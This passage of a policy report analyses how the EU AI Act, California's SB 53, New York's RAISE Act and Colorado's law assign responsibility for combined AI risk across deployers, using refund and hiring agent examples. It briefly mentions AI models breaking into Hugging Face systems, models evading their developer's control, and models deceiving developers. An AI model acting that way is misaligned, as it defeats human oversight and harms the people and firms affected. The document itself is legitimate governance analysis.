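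METR is now better able to check Anthropic's work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for METR to review the incidents independently, under an agreement that gives it wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. In October, Anthropic also announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The evaluators can check whether Anthropic searched properly and whether its conclusions follow, but they cannot learn from Anthropic's records what happened after a hospital or bank acted on a model's answer.

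The deployers have that information. A bank knows which payments it had to reverse, and a retailer knows which refunds it should not have issued. To assess the total risk, somebody would have to combine the provider's knowledge of the model, the hosts' records of use and the deployers' records of harm. A government body could do this if it had the legal power to demand all three, and it could also compare models from different providers. EU law already requires providers of the most capable models to assess the risks those models create, but that duty does not by itself give providers their customers' records.

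A simpler improvement would be for deployers to report serious failures to Anthropic in a standard form, including the model version, the permissions the model had and the damage done. They would not have to share ordinary conversations. Anthropic could then compare failures at different customers and look for a shared cause, as drug regulators do with side effects. It would still need to know how many of the deployments that reported nothing had been checking for failures.

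Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an external review of an entire risk assessment, but had not done so for the August edition. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

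## The EU AI Act: separate duties for models and for uses

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on companies that make general-purpose models and on companies that use AI. It has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. An AI system is a working tool, such as a program that sorts job applications, and its requirements depend on what it is for. The requirements for a general-purpose model depend mainly on how capable it is. Some model providers must assess risks from the use of their models throughout the EU, although the Act gives them few ways to find out what those uses are.

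### From intended purpose to general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act followed the pattern of EU product safety law. The maker of a medical device states what the device is for, looks for dangers in that use and tells hospitals how to use it safely. The Act treats AI systems in much the same way. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider has in mind, including "the specific context and conditions of use", according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's opening chapter. An operating envelope is a more detailed version of an intended purpose.

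The strictness of the rules depends on the system's purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and a group of high-risk uses that includes sorting CVs and scoring people's credit. Chatbots and some other systems must meet transparency rules. The Act sets no requirements for the remaining systems, which were estimated to make up 85% of the total when the European Commission prepared its proposal.

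A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because its provider has no single use in mind. If the rules depended only on purpose, nobody would have to assess the model until another company built a high-risk system on it. That company would then be responsible for training it had not done and could not examine. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes the final law as a shift from earlier drafts that dealt only with end uses. Teichmann justifies separate duties partly on the grounds that developers control a model's training and built-in safeguards, while deployers control who uses it, for which tasks and whether a person checks the results.

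The Act's duties for uses fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety questions need a context, while its duties for models are based on the assumption that some risks deserve attention before anyone knows the context. Neither set of duties specifies which sense of total risk a company should use. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, which is close to expected harm. This definition doesn't settle whether to count one deployment or all of them, or whether many failures on the same day are worse than the same failures spread over a year.

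### What counts as systemic risk

The model track has a basic set of duties for every general-purpose model and a stricter set for models with systemic risk. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* has three parts. A systemic risk:

- is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models;
- has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
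- can spread "at scale across the value chain", the chain of companies from the model's provider to the final user.

The third part covers common-cause failure through shared weights. The first part is narrower. If thousands of employers used an outdated model that misjudged the same applicants, the harm would come from the number of employers using it, not from any advanced capability.

The Act's recitals, which explain its articles but do not override them, give more weight to reach. According to Recital 110, systemic risks increase with both a model's capabilities and its reach. Under Recital 111, a model can be classed as posing systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes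 a way to measure reach. The study also covers risks from bias, which become systemic when many people use the same model.

### Counting computation and counting users

Under Article 51, a model enters the stricter group if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as addition and multiplication.

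A common approximation for the computation used in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

This figure does not depend on how many users the model has. Suppose model A is above the threshold and handles 1,000 tasks a day, while model B is below it and handles 100 million. If both fail once in a million tasks, model A fails about once every three years and model B fails 100 times a day, yet the presumption covers only model A. Ignoring the number of users makes sense for dangers such as help with biological weapons, where a single use could be catastrophic, but it makes the threshold a poor guide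 to harm that builds up through ordinary use.

According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest the presumption only with evidence about the model's capabilities. Showing that the model has few customers would therefore not be enough.

Users do count when the Commission considers designating a model. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria. The first four, in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used, and the kinds of input and output, such as text or images. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a copy of the Act, gives the others:

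- performance on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- a high impact on the EU market due to reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model;
- the number of registered end users.

A model that passes 10,000 business users is not automatically classified as having systemic risk, because the count satisfies only one of the seven criteria. The count also matters little for the largest providers, whose leading models were presumably trained with enough computation to fall in the stricter group anyway. It matters more for models trained with less computation than the threshold.

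Registered users are also an imperfect measure of reach. If 50 software companies build products on a model and each sells to 1,000 businesses, the model's provider may have 50 registered business users while 50,000 businesses depend on the model. Someone who downloads the weights may not register. The count also does not distinguish between 10,000 companies that let a model draft letters and 10,000 that let it pay invoices. The European Commission can take autonomy and tools into account under the fifth criterion, and its advice on AI agents says these "can be decisive" in designating a model. But each deployer chooses its own tools and permissions, and can change them after the Commission has assessed the model.

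Some copies may fall outside the Act entirely, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot rely on this exception for every model they keep in-house. The article's example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. Anthropic also considers a catastrophe more likely to start from internal use than from customers' use. If the exception covered internal models, the Act would leave out what may be the most dangerous deployments.

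### Duties and information along the chain

The table shows the main duties of each role. A company can have more than one role.

| Role | Main duties | Information to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of any general-purpose model | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | The model's capabilities and limits, to companies that build on it |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The duties above, plus testing, security, and assessing and reducing systemic risks across the EU | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
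| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, make human oversight possible, show that the system meets the rules, monitor it after sale | Instructions for use, to deployers; serious incidents, to national authorities |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs for at least six months | Risks and serious incidents, to the system's provider and the authorities; notice to the people affected |

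The second row contains the Act's closest equivalent to a duty to consider total risk. Article 55 requires these providers to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", including risks from the model's use, so a provider cannot meet the duty by assessing one customer at a time. But the duty covers only risks that meet the definition above, and it gives providers no right to see customers' records. It also applies to each provider's own models, so these rules don't require anyone to check whether models from different companies share the same errors.

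Article 26, in the last row, requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. The instructions therefore work like an operating envelope that the provider writes and the deployer must legally follow. A deployer that has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority. Banks can meet Article 26's monitoring duty by following financial rules on their internal governance, but those rules concern each bank separately.

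The information has to pass through more companies than the table shows. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes several arrangements. A company might build a high-risk system on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT model. Microsoft may lack full information about the model and so be unable to pass on everything its customer needs. In another, a company rents the model through a cloud service and has no contract with the model's provider.

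Agents can bring more models and outside services into an AI system. Schnurr's example is a financial adviser that combines separate agents for data analysis, trading analysis, executing trades and judging risk, each of which may run on a different model. The combination can behave in ways that none of the models does alone, so documentation for each model is not enough to assess it. The agents may also call a search engine or another web service, whose owner may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system.

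Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in writing what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A company that publishes a general-purpose model's weights for anyone to download therefore seems to need a written agreement with everyone who builds a high-risk system with the model, even though it may not know who they are.

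### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 also moves duties from one company to another. A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these can happen without any programming. Suppose an employer subscribes to a general assistant for writing emails, then tells it to rank job applicants. The use is now high-risk, so the employer has taken on a provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's. It has to set up risk management and show that the system meets the Act's requirements, although it did not build the assistant.

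Amendments that took effect in July 2026 set out what the assistant's original provider must then supply, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying beforehand that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. An employer that did so anyway would be breaking those terms and would have a provider's duties without this help.

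Becoming the provider of a general-purpose model is much harder. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes a model provider if it modifies a model using more than a third of the original training computation. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/150,000 of the original training. To reach one third, the company would have to train it on 5 trillion tokens.

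This spares most businesses from duties they could hardly fulfil. But computation is a weak measure of how much a modification changes risk, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computation threshold with a structured search for new or increased risks. They also argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under EU product liability law, so that the same change would shift responsibilities under both the AI Act and liability law.

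### The refund agent under the Act

The retailer in the earlier example built its refund agent around another company's model and runs it under its own name. It is therefore both the provider and the deployer of the agent. The model's provider must give the retailer documentation about the model, and customers must be able to tell they are dealing with AI.

Paying refunds is not a high-risk use, so the Act requires little else. The retailer does not have to declare an operating envelope, test the agent, keep logs or report mistaken refunds. The Act leaves spending limits to the retailer, though consumer law and payments law still apply.

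Suppose the same wording defeats the agent at 1,000 shops, each with the same $20,000 daily limit. Together, the shops could lose $20 million a day. No shop has to consider that total, and the AI Act does not require a shop to consider even its own loss. Reporting rules for high-risk systems might not help even if they applied, because a serious incident has to involve death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A loss of $20,000 might not qualify, and each shop would judge only its own loss.

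The model's provider would have to consider the $20 million only if refund fraud amounted to a systemic risk. That seems unlikely, since the risk would have to be specific to the most advanced models and significantly affect the EU market. Light rules are reasonable as long as each shop can cap its loss in ordinary code. But the Act classifies the agent by its purpose, not by whether there is a cap, so 1,000 shops without limits would face the same light rules.

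### A hiring agent under the Act

Hiring is a high-risk use. Suppose a software company builds a CV-screening agent on a general-purpose model and sells it to 100 employers. The software company is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employers are its deployers. Each employer has to assign a competent person to oversee the agent, monitor how the agent works, and tell applicants that AI is helping to make the decision.

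The software company must also monitor the agent after selling it, which means it must "collect and review experience gained from the use" of the product. This gives one company a reason to review the agent's use at all 100 employers. It could find that the agent makes the same mistake everywhere and correct it once.

Suppose ten employers build their own screening agents on the same model. Each is the provider of a separate high-risk system, with its own risk management and monitoring. If all ten wrongly reject a good applicant, the rejections appear in ten sets of logs that nobody has a duty to compare. Monitoring under the Act combines experience of the same product, even though other products may run on the same weights.

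Monitoring a single product could also miss people whom every employer rejects. To find them, the software company would have to link each person's applications across employers, which the general duty to monitor does not explicitly require.

The European Union's July 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), widen an exception that lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception originally covered providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A model's provider could therefore check for discrimination against groups itself, but this would not identify individuals whom every employer rejects for other reasons.

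Unlawful discrimination discovered by an employer may count as a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If it does, the employer must immediately tell first the software company and then the national authority. The Act has no matching rule requiring the software company to tell the model's provider. If a flaw in the model's weights caused 100 such incidents in different products, spread evenly over the EU's 27 countries, each national authority would receive three or four reports. The authorities could find the common cause only by comparing reports and identifying the model behind each product.

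If a model has systemic risk, its provider may have a duty to consider the combined effect. Large-scale discrimination could harm fundamental rights, and Recital 110 mentions discriminatory content. However, a provider could argue that ranking CVs does not require the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the risk is not specific to them. The definition of systemic risk does not make clear how far it covers harms that come mainly from a model's reach, and the answer has practical consequences for job applicants.

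### The Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can rely on codes of practice to show that they meet their duties, according to *Article 55 obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Independent experts drafted the current Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter specifies much of what the Act states only in general terms.

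The chapter lists sources of systemic risk that providers should consider, including the numbers of business users and end users and the model's interactions with other AI systems. It gives no formula for combining them. Providers have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words rather than numbers, as Anthropic did in its August assessment. They do not have to estimate how many customers would fail together.

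Providers also have to consider how other companies will build on the model. Their tests should match the expected conditions of use, including the tools and software that customers are likely to connect. A provider that sells a model for use in agents would therefore not meet the standard by testing it only as a chatbot. Providers have to test realistic kinds of use, but they do not have to examine each customer's system.

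Providers' duty to monitor models after release covers incidents at deployers. Providers must look for serious incidents and make it easier for downstream companies and users to report them, for instance by telling them which channels to use. Deployers do not sign the Code, so it cannot oblige them to report incidents.

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers also assess any other systemic risks they identify in their own search. Phishing may fall partly under cyberattacks. A provider would assess identical errors in hiring only if it decided they were a systemic risk.

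The Code requires each provider to make named people responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four functions: overseeing risk management, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is sound. These people also need enough money, staff, information and computing power. The arrangement makes it harder for a risk to be left unassigned between departments of one company, but it does not cover risks left unassigned between a provider and its customers.

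### Powers over models arrive first

The duties of model providers and those of deployers of high-risk systems follow very different timetables. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives the starting date for providers, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives the dates for deployers.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of model providers |
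| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices |

The Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore 3% for any provider with a turnover above €500 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can also fine a provider simply for refusing to supply information.

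The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler infers that the office expects providers to have checked which rules apply to them and prepared their documents. The office has also opened a channel for reports from companies that build on a model. This channel could be used to collect evidence from many products, although most deployers are not obliged to use it.

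The amending regulation gives two delays as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules: the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that will check compliance. As a result, for 16 months the Commission can enforce a model provider's duty to assess risks from use, while a company that screens job applicants has no duty under the Act to keep logs or report incidents. The provider must therefore assess those risks without much of the evidence that the Act will later require others to collect.

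Starting with models still has advantages, because there are far fewer model providers than deployers and a correction to the weights can reach every product that uses the provider's interface. Laws on discrimination, consumer protection and personal data still apply to deployers. The delay is most damaging for harms that appear only in use, such as rejections by many employers, because tests of the model alone are least likely to reveal them.

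Supervision will remain divided after 2027. Under the amended Act, the AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, it also supervises systems that a model's provider, or another company in the same group, builds on that model. National authorities still supervise other companies' deployments. The AI Office would therefore generally supervise an agent that Anthropic builds on Claude and sells under its own name, while a German authority would supervise a hiring agent that a German software company builds on the same model.

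### What providers can foresee and deployers can inspect

Model providers object that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Hacker and Holweg largely agree, arguing that a provider should not generally be liable for risks that arise solely from how a customer applies its model. They allow exceptions, for example when the provider failed to warn about a known limitation. One customer may use a model to write a birthday poem, while another chooses a riskier use of the same model, such as giving mental health advice.

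One proposed way to divide responsibility when something goes wrong is for the provider to keep the original version of the model, so that investigators can repeat the request on it. If the original behaves properly under standard conditions, they can reasonably attribute the fault to the customer's changes or to the setting. This could work well for frequent errors, but rare ones are harder to reproduce. If the original model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 98% chance that 20 repetitions would all produce harmless answers. Investigators might then blame the customer for a flaw in the original model that affects every other customer too.

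The objection about foresight is also less persuasive for total risk than for individual harms. A provider can estimate how often its model fails under thousands of different instructions, as the forecasting experiments did with system prompts, without foreseeing a particular bank's decision to automate loans. Teichmann points out that providers can foresee generic dangers, such as disinformation or help with malware. It is harder for a provider to learn how much authority customers give the model, as in Anthropic's case.

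Deployers make the opposite complaint, that the law holds them responsible for systems they cannot inspect. Trade secrets also limit what a provider has to disclose. A deployer can cap refunds without knowing how the model works, but hiring has no equivalent limit. To find out whether a model misjudges certain applicants, an employer needs either good information from the provider or extensive tests of its own.

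Hacker and Holweg propose that the provider test the original model in general conditions and that the customer test the adapted model in its intended setting. They think the two tests together can give comprehensive coverage. This may be right for a single system, but separate tests would not show which systems would fail at the same time.

Schnurr warns that suppliers may stop serving high-risk uses, such as medical treatment, if they find their duties to share information excessive or unclear. Schnurr wrote for CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, but the concern is plausible because a search engine with millions of automated users could hardly negotiate with each of them. Schnurr therefore recommends flexible principles with worked examples, and rules that do not extend the requirements for high-risk systems to every software supplier.

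Some improvements would be fairly easy to make. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. If each high-risk system also had to list its model and version in that database, authorities could see which products share weights without reading anyone's conversations. Article 25 lets the AI Office publish voluntary terms for contracts between companies that build high-risk systems and their suppliers, mainly to get information from the suppliers to those companies. These contracts could also require the companies to send the model's provider the kind of failure reports suggested earlier for Anthropic's customers.

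## US state laws: catastrophe thresholds and duties of care

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so state legislatures have written most of the American rules on who is responsible for an AI model. California and New York place duties on the companies that train the largest models and define the danger by how much harm it could cause. Colorado regulates systems that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and divides the duties between their developers and the organisations that use them.

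Of the three laws, only California's is in effect as of December 2026. New York's and Colorado's are due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Colorado rewrote its law in May 2026 and removed the duty of care, which had been its central feature.

### Duties on the largest developers

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of "frontier models". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. This is ten times the EU's threshold. A 400-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens exceeds the EU threshold but would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's. California also has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate a model below its threshold based partly on how many businesses use it.

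Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries cover an important part of the total risk, because Anthropic considered a catastrophe more likely to start with its internal use than with its customers.

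New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The remaining differences mostly concern enforcement, as the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shows:

| | California | New York |
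|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if somebody is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
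| Extra duties for large developers | None | File a statement of ownership and contacts; pay a share of the office's costs |

The penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

Neither law creates a general duty of care. In SB 53, the words "due care" appear only in the legislature's opening findings. A large developer can incur a penalty for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements, or ignoring its own framework, but not simply because its model caused harm.

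### What counts as a catastrophe

Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that meets three conditions:

- The developer's model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
- The harm would come from "a single incident".
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

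New York's definition, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, has the same single-incident wording. The original December 2025 version set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment specified that the harm must come from a single incident. New York therefore lowered the number of casualties that count as a catastrophe but made it harder to argue that many smaller harms add up to one.

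### One hundred losses of $20 million

Suppose 100 companies each run an agent on the same frontier model, and over a year each agent causes a separate $20 million loss. Assume for now that the two laws cover this kind of conduct. The losses total $2 billion, which is twice the threshold, but each incident is only a fiftieth of the threshold. Neither law requires the developer to assess this risk, even if the developer could predict the total accurately.

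The developer would not have to report the losses either. Some critical safety incidents have no minimum size, such as a loss of control that injures somebody, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Financial losses alone count only if they result from a catastrophic risk, so the $1 billion threshold applies again.

Suppose one fault in the weights causes all 100 losses on the same day. Neither law defines "incident", so whether the losses count as one incident depends on interpretation. They have the same cause and date, and the definition refers to an incident involving "a frontier model", which all 100 agents share. But each company chose its own instructions and tools, and each loss fell on a different victim. A company could argue that the $20 million loss its agent caused would have happened even if the other 99 companies had switched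 their agents off.

Insurers and their customers have disputed similar wording. After the September 11 attacks, juries had to decide whether the two planes that hit the World Trade Center caused one insured occurrence or two, and reached different answers for insurers with different policies.

Treating the same-day losses as one incident better fits the purpose of a catastrophe law. Suppose each of the 100 deployments has a 1% chance each year of a $20 million loss. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year is effectively zero, because more than 50 deployments would have to fail. If a shared fault makes them all fail together, the chance is 1%, although the expected loss is the same. A threshold based on size can distinguish these cases only if losses with a common cause count together.

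Harder cases remain even on that reading. If the companies install a faulty update at different times, the losses might be spread over six weeks, but the reporting form refers to "the date" of the incident. If some companies have fine-tuned their copies, a developer could argue that the incident involved several models.

These questions may stay open for some time. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not its definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new office has rulemaking authority, and its annual reports, which start in 2028, must include any changes to the law that the office recommends.

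The condition about conduct excludes many shared faults, however one counts incidents. If the fault makes 100 banks' agents misjudge loans or pay the wrong supplier, their mistake would not be theft if a person made it, so the $2 billion loss would fall outside both laws unless the agents had also done something else on the list, such as evading control. The laws also would not cover employers who all wrongly reject the same applicants.

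Deployers' limits can also affect whether losses meet the threshold. Theft by an agent counts only if nobody meaningfully oversaw the agent. If people were supervising the agents at 50 of the 100 companies, a court might exclude those companies' losses. The remaining losses would total exactly $1 billion, and the laws require more than that. A developer may not know how many of its customers supervise their agents, though that number could determine whether it has a catastrophic risk to manage.

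A developer also can't report losses it doesn't know about, and neither law requires deployers to tell the developer about them. A deployer could report a loss directly to the two state offices, which accept incident reports from the public, but the offices don't have to review reports from anyone except developers. If 100 companies each reported a $20 million loss, an official who read all the reports might notice the common cause, but nobody would have a duty to look for it.

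### Colorado's duty of care and its replacement

Colorado's law came closer to a general duty. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers of high-risk AI systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* explains that deployers had the same duty. A developer that sold one screening system to 100 employers would arguably have had to consider foreseeable discrimination at all of them, because the duty protected consumers in general rather than only one customer's applicants.

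Nobody has been able to test that argument. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026, and xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, challenged it in federal court. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general also said he would not enforce the law that summer.

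On May 14, the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, which seems to leave the 2024 duties formally in force for the six months before then. Only the attorney general can enforce those duties, so they have had little practical effect.

The new law omits the duty of reasonable care, along with mandatory impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions in seven areas: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. The duties are mainly about information:

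| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developer | Describe the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, training data and limitations; explain how to monitor it and review its decisions; tell deployers about important updates |
| Deployer | Tell people it uses the system; explain the system's part in an adverse decision within 30 days; let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, get a human review |
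| Both | Keep records of compliance for at least three years |

The start date could still change. Davis Polk says it depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules, and the Colorado Department of Law scheduled a public hearing on them for October 26 in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could also delay it.

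### Who pays when a screening system discriminates

Colorado's new law does not require anyone to assess combined harm, but its liability rules give some companies a reason to. Developers and deployers can both be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and courts must decide each one's share of the fault. Developers are liable only for uses they intended, advertised or agreed to. A contract generally cannot make one side cover the other's share of the damages. Colorado law is clearer on vendor liability than federal law, where the question is still being litigated in *Mobley v. Workday*.

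Suppose a vendor's screening system unlawfully discriminates at 100 employers, causing $1 million in damages at each, and courts find the vendor 60% at fault. Each employer owes $400,000, while the vendor owes $60 million. The vendor therefore has a strong financial reason to consider the total damages, while no employer has any. That incentive covers only unlawful discrimination, not every wrongful rejection.

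The incentive may also not apply to the company that trained the underlying model. A company that makes a component counts as a developer only if it designed or marketed the component for such decisions or meets a similar condition. It is exempt if someone builds the component into a covered system without the company's knowledge. A general chat assistant can fall outside the law if nobody configures or intends it for these decisions and its usage policy forbids that use.

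An employer that builds a system only for internal use is not a developer either. If ten employers each build a screening agent on the same general-purpose model, there might be ten deployers and no developer under Colorado law. A flaw in the shared weights could affect applicants to all ten, and no company would have a developer's duty to warn the others.

Rejected applicants can ask each employer for the name and version of the system it used and the name of its developer. An applicant rejected by several employers could thus discover that they all used the same product, as the job seeker Kyle Behm eventually did. But employers do not have to name the model inside the product, so products with different names could still run on the same model without the applicant knowing.

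The law does not cover the retailer's refund agent, because refunds are not among the seven areas. As in Europe, the retailer decides the agent's spending limits.

### Regulating the use, the model or the company

Colorado regulates how AI is used, while California and New York apply criteria to both the model and the company. American policymakers have disagreed for several years about which approach to take.

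Supporters of use-based regulation argue that a technology becomes dangerous only when someone applies it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made this case in 2024 against SB 1047, an earlier California bill, comparing AI to an electric motor that can power a blender or a guided bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on context supports this view. A rule about lending or hiring can also cover every kind of software that banks or employers use, regardless of how much computation went into it.

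Use-based rules make each deployer responsible for its own part of the harm. In the example of the 100 losses, they could create 100 separate duties, each covering a $20 million loss, and no duty covering the $2 billion total. The exceptions are a vendor that sells the same product to many deployers and a regulator that oversees a whole industry, such as a banking supervisor, but neither would look at a model's uses across unrelated industries.

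The main argument for model-based regulation is that the developer controls training and built-in safeguards, a point Teichmann emphasises. The developer is also the only company connected to all 100 deployments. Critics object that a model's size is a poor indicator of where people use it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a version of this objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, a year before he signed SB 53.

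A model-based law could make the developer responsible for a model's total risk across all its deployers, as Article 55 of the EU AI Act partly does for systemic risks. However, it would not cover harm that spans several models. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents involved four Claude models, so someone assessing each model separately might have missed their common cause.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying special rules to a company based on its characteristics, such as its spending on AI research and development, instead of the computation used to train a particular model. They argue that training computation is an increasingly poor guide to risk, and that rules on how AI is used can burden many ordinary businesses. Regulating the company also covers its security, its internal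 use of models and its general conduct.

Their approach would suit Anthropic's incidents and the gap in its biological filters, since both were failures of the company's operations. It would also naturally make one organisation responsible for the combined risk of all its models. A spending threshold could miss a small company whose cheap model reaches millions of people, but so could a threshold based on computation.

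Still, a test for which companies have duties does not determine which harms those duties cover. SB 53 is already partly entity-based, because its heaviest duties depend on revenue and a large developer's framework has to cover all of its frontier models. The 100 separate losses fall outside SB 53 because of how the law defines a catastrophe. If California only replaced the computation threshold with one based on research spending, the developer would still have no duty to consider the $2 billion.

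A legislature that wanted to make someone responsible for a shared model's total harm could require the developer to add up losses with the same cause over a year, whichever company suffered them. It would also have to require deployers to report those losses. This would cover a shared fault but not 100 unrelated failures. To cover those, the developer would need to estimate expected harm across all uses. None of these measures would cover errors that models from different companies have in common, because finding those would take a regulator able to compare the companies' models.

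### Federal limits on state laws

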